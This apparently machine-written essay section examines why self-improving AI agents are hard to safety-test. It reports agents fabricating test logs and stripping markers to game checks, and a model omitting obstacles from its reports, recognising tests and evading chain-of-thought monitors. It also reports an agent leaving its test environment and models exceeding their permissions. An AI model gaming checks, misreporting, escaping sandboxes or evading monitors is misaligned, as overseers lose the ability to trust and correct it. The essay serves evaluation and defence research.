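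Forecasters can avoid the problem of scale by predicting specific events, such as whether a model will prove a named theorem or break into a given test network by a certain date. Such forecasts can be clearly right or wrong. But someone has to think of the event first, which was also the difficulty with OpenAI's next models.

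## Why are self-improving systems hard to test?

A company that can't predict what its next model will be able to do can still test the model before anyone uses it. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, because people use the same version that passed the test. A self-improving system keeps changing after the test, so the results may no longer hold.

### Safety that wears off

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for safety before and after they improved themselves. It uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise from self-improvement, without an attacker or anyone training the agent to misbehave. It covers changes to four parts of an agent: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers).

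Shao and colleagues tested models that had changed their own weights by training with Absolute Zero, the system that writes and solves its own small programs. All of them did worse on safety tests after the training. The researchers then repeated the training on two models with 7 billion weights each, testing them every 10 steps for 200 steps, and safety declined gradually. It declined even when the practice data contained nothing overtly harmful. A short course of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself. Another agent, which operates a computer, avoided phishing websites and refused harmful instructions before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

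Safety also fell in agents whose weights stayed the same. One coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds, wrote down strategies for itself and then received requests for harmful code. In the workflow test, an automatic search for a better way to write programs led to a procedure that produced three answers and chose one. It tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed response to a harmful request could also be the most harmful.

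| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory figures compare an agent with no notes to one with many, so some of the drop may come from the longer prompt rather than the lessons in the notes.

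Frequent enough testing will reveal a gradual decline, but it may miss a sudden one. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60, so an approval given at round 50 would have been out of date ten rounds later. Between those two tests, the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

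An agent with broad access can also pass a safety test and then install a harmful tool. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7% of the time, or 69% when told to check for safety first. When agents reused tools they had made themselves for a second job that carried a security risk, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Neither result shows that the agents became less safe, since they may have been this careless from the start.

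### Checks within the agent's reach

A self-improvement loop keeps whatever scores well, including changes that defeat the scoring. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which edits its own scaffold and keeps an archive of versions. Some of its agents produced logs of tests they had not run, then relied on the invented results. In a separate experiment, its developers had the system try to reduce such inventions and scored each version with an automatic check that looked for markers in the agent's output. One version scored well by removing the markers, without solving the problem. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) mentions the removal alongside the DGM's gains on SWE-bench, but the two come from different experiments.

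Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in isolation and kept a record of its changes so people could trace them. Tracing what happened gets harder as the number of changes grows.

Current models differ widely in how often they game a test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the startup Gray Swan on 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

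Even the lowest of these rates adds up over a long loop. If each edit has a 0.8% chance of gaming the check, the chance that at least one of 100 edits games it is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it is about 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because edits in a real loop are not independent and Gray Swan did not measure self-modification. They also leave out selection, which makes the problem worse. If an honest edit typically gains one point and one that games the check gains ten, the loop will keep the edit that games the check and build on it.

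### How much evidence a change needs

A loop can also go wrong without gaming anything, if it makes too many changes on too little evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a version of this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

One of their examples is a program that learns to label numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus. It draws a curve and answers "plus" wherever the curve lies above zero. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it can fit any labels on two points, but it can't fit plus, minus, plus on three in a row. A polynomial of degree d can cross zero up to d times, so it can fit any labels on d + 1 points. The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way.

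Suppose the program may raise d to improve its score on 50 examples. Once d reaches 49, it can label all 50 correctly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. With such random labels, it would have a perfect score on those examples but do no better than chance on the next one.

The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one source that never changes, and that errors have a maximum size. The agent adopts a change only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, the score it uses to judge itself. Some fixed number of examples is enough to learn well from any source if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. A series of changes that each raise the agent's score can therefore remove the guarantee that it can learn, which Wang and colleagues call the utility-learning tension.

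Their safeguard, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

- error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ
- the new version stays within a family of rules that people fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error and the true one. It counts twice because the old and new measurements could both be off. τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the loop can accept at most ten changes.

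This guarantee needs a lot of data. Up to a constant factor,

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With the constant set to 1, K = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 50, ε is about 0.28. The measured error would have to fall by more than 56 points before a change counted. SICA, the coding agent that chose its versions on 50 tasks, gained 36 points in its entire run, so a gate this strict would have rejected every change.

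The formula covers the worst possible source of examples, and real sources are easier to learn from. Large neural networks have enormous capacity and still do well on new data, so learning can succeed without the guarantee. The theorem also assumes an unchanging source, which excludes much of what the catastrophic-risk claim is about, such as new environments and shifting demands. I therefore take the theorem as a warning about small test sets rather than a forecast.

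Wang and colleagues add that Two-Gate works only if the agent can't weaken the gate, a condition that applies well beyond their model. Either people keep the gate out of the agent's reach, or every change to it must preserve the limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the second case.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training, where human corrections are also a finite set of examples. If an agent's capacity grows without limit, a thousand corrections might fix only those thousand cases. The agent could then behave well in a test even though it no longer responds properly to correction. This argument depends on the same worst-case reasoning, so it identifies a possible failure without showing how likely it is.

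### What a closed test leaves out

The claim about breadth and pressure concerns systems with access to live environments, but most tests take place in closed ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of how its original time-horizon tasks differed from real work. All had automatic scoring, and none involved other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. The tasks therefore included almost no opponents and little scarcity, two of the main stressors in the claim.

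Testers can add simulated opponents and budgets, but a simulated internet contains only what somebody thought to put in it. An agent might fail to find a route to a new ability because the simulation doesn't include one. The route may exist on the real internet, but the agent may also do harm there. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident.

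OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A score of zero does not rule out rare failures, because 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

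### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test is most useful when the model acts as it would in real use, which is less certain if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on its newest models, on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The two models performed about the same on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

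Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores from successive models as a sign that their real behaviour is getting worse. For example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor breaks the rule in 50% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 5% again.

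Testers can't easily tell whether a model that recognises a test would behave the same way elsewhere. It may, and nothing in these findings shows that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse in real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in the software around a hard problem. GPT-6 Astra never tried the shortcut, but in half of the runs it reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it. Its good behaviour could reflect a general respect for limits or a correct guess about the test.

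An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Such reviews provide weaker evidence as models get better at evading monitors.

A self-improvement loop could make the problem worse. If the versions that recognise a test also score higher on it, the loop will select for recognition even though nobody intended that. This risk is plausible, but the results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't measure it.

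### Tests that run out

Even a fair test stops being useful when models pass nearly all of it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in METR's expanded set. This makes a model's upper limit hard to locate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

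Harder tasks cost more to build. METR needs skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so those tasks would not stay hard for long.

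Measured trends in AI capability are more dependable than measured levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rule that takes effect at a particular time horizon could therefore take effect much too early or too late, even if the trend is right.

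*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports new results that include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing research directions needs this sort of judgment, so it matters a great deal for whether gains can compound. But judgment is slow to test because people have to do the marking, and experts may disagree about the right answer.

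Testers can also lose their control group when people don't want to work without AI. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. That August, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that the results are unreliable, partly because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

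AI reduced the time per task by 18% among programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. The people and tasks missing from the trial were probably those with the most to gain, so METR thinks the true benefit is likely larger. One design METR is considering would give everyone fixed tasks. This would remove some of the problem but show less about what programmers choose to do with AI.

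When a direct test is unavailable, companies rely on indirect arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. But an inadequately supported argument is a poor basis for judging the next model, even if its conclusion about this one was right.

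### What testers can do

The easiest precaution is to keep the scoring program, the hidden tasks and the logs on a computer the agent can't change. The agent submits its work and gets back a score. This would have stopped the version of the DGM that removed its markers only if the check had used independent records, such as the computer's log of commands, instead of text the agent produced. An agent can still mislead a scorer it can't edit, so people also need to read a random sample of the work.

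Testers should repeat safety tests after a set number of changes and after any unusual event, such as a new tool or a sudden rise in score. In the refund experiment, testing after every round would have revealed the collapse almost immediately. Developers also need old versions that they can restore.

Comparing versions requires a large held-out test that stays the same. If a version passes about half of 200 tasks, its score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a five-point difference between two versions may be due to chance. Testers also need to add harder tasks while the old ones can still distinguish between versions, so that the two sets overlap. METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement.

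Developers can widen an agent's access in stages. The agent might start with recorded web pages, move on to live pages that it can only read, and then take a few kinds of action that a person approves one at a time. It would move up only after passing the tests at its current stage. This limits the damage from unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way at the next stage, where it has new options.

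Outsiders depend on companies for much of the evidence. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the company has committed to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Useful disclosures would include the number of changes since the last safety test, the results that went against the company's conclusion, and which parts of the system the AI could edit.

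### Varying breadth and pressure separately

None of these measures would show whether breadth and pressure speed up self-improvement. For that, researchers could run a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of two conditions. Four groups of identical agents would improve themselves for the same number of rounds, with the same total computing power:

- narrow access and no opponent
- broad access and no opponent
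- narrow access and an opponent
- broad access and an opponent.

The narrow groups would practise in one kind of environment and the broad groups in a hundred, with equal numbers of tasks. The opponent would be a task-setter that learns and earns a reward when the agent fails. Groups without an opponent would get tasks from a program that adjusts the difficulty to the agent, as in RLVE, so that the opponent's effect could be separated from the effect of practising at a suitable difficulty. The opponent's computing power would count towards its group's total. A shortage of computing power could not serve as the pressure, because the groups would then have unequal amounts of it.

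After each round, researchers would remove the opponent and test every agent on hidden tasks of unfamiliar kinds. They would count cheating and safety failures separately, and write down beforehand which abilities they expected. The following numbers are invented, and show gains in percentage points:

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 10 | 14 |
| Opponent | 12 | 21 |

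Here breadth adds 4 points without an opponent and 9 with one. The 5-point difference is the interaction, the extra effect of combining the two conditions. The catastrophic-risk claim is usually about systems with both, but separate experiments on breadth and pressure can't detect an interaction.

An interaction between breadth of access and pressure would be expensive to detect. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 45 runs in each of four groups, or 180 in all. At SICA's cost of $7,000 per run, that is about $1.3 million. Detecting an average effect of breadth of the same size would take only a quarter as many runs, because it averages the effects of breadth at the two pressure levels, while the interaction is the difference between them.

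A clear result would still apply mainly to systems like those in the experiment. A larger pool of tasks helped DeepMind's larger AdA networks more than its smaller ones, so breadth might have no effect on a small agent and a large effect on a big one. The ability to build tools helped strong models but made GPT-5-Nano worse. Repeating the experiment with models of three or four sizes would show whether the effects grow with size, but a trend across small models could miss a threshold that only larger models reach. An experiment on scaffolds would also provide little evidence about systems that retrain their weights or help a whole company build the next model. Even a hundred simulated environments would still be closed off from the real world. To test the claim as stated, a company would have to give its most capable agents live access and an opponent before it knew whether that combination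 was safe.
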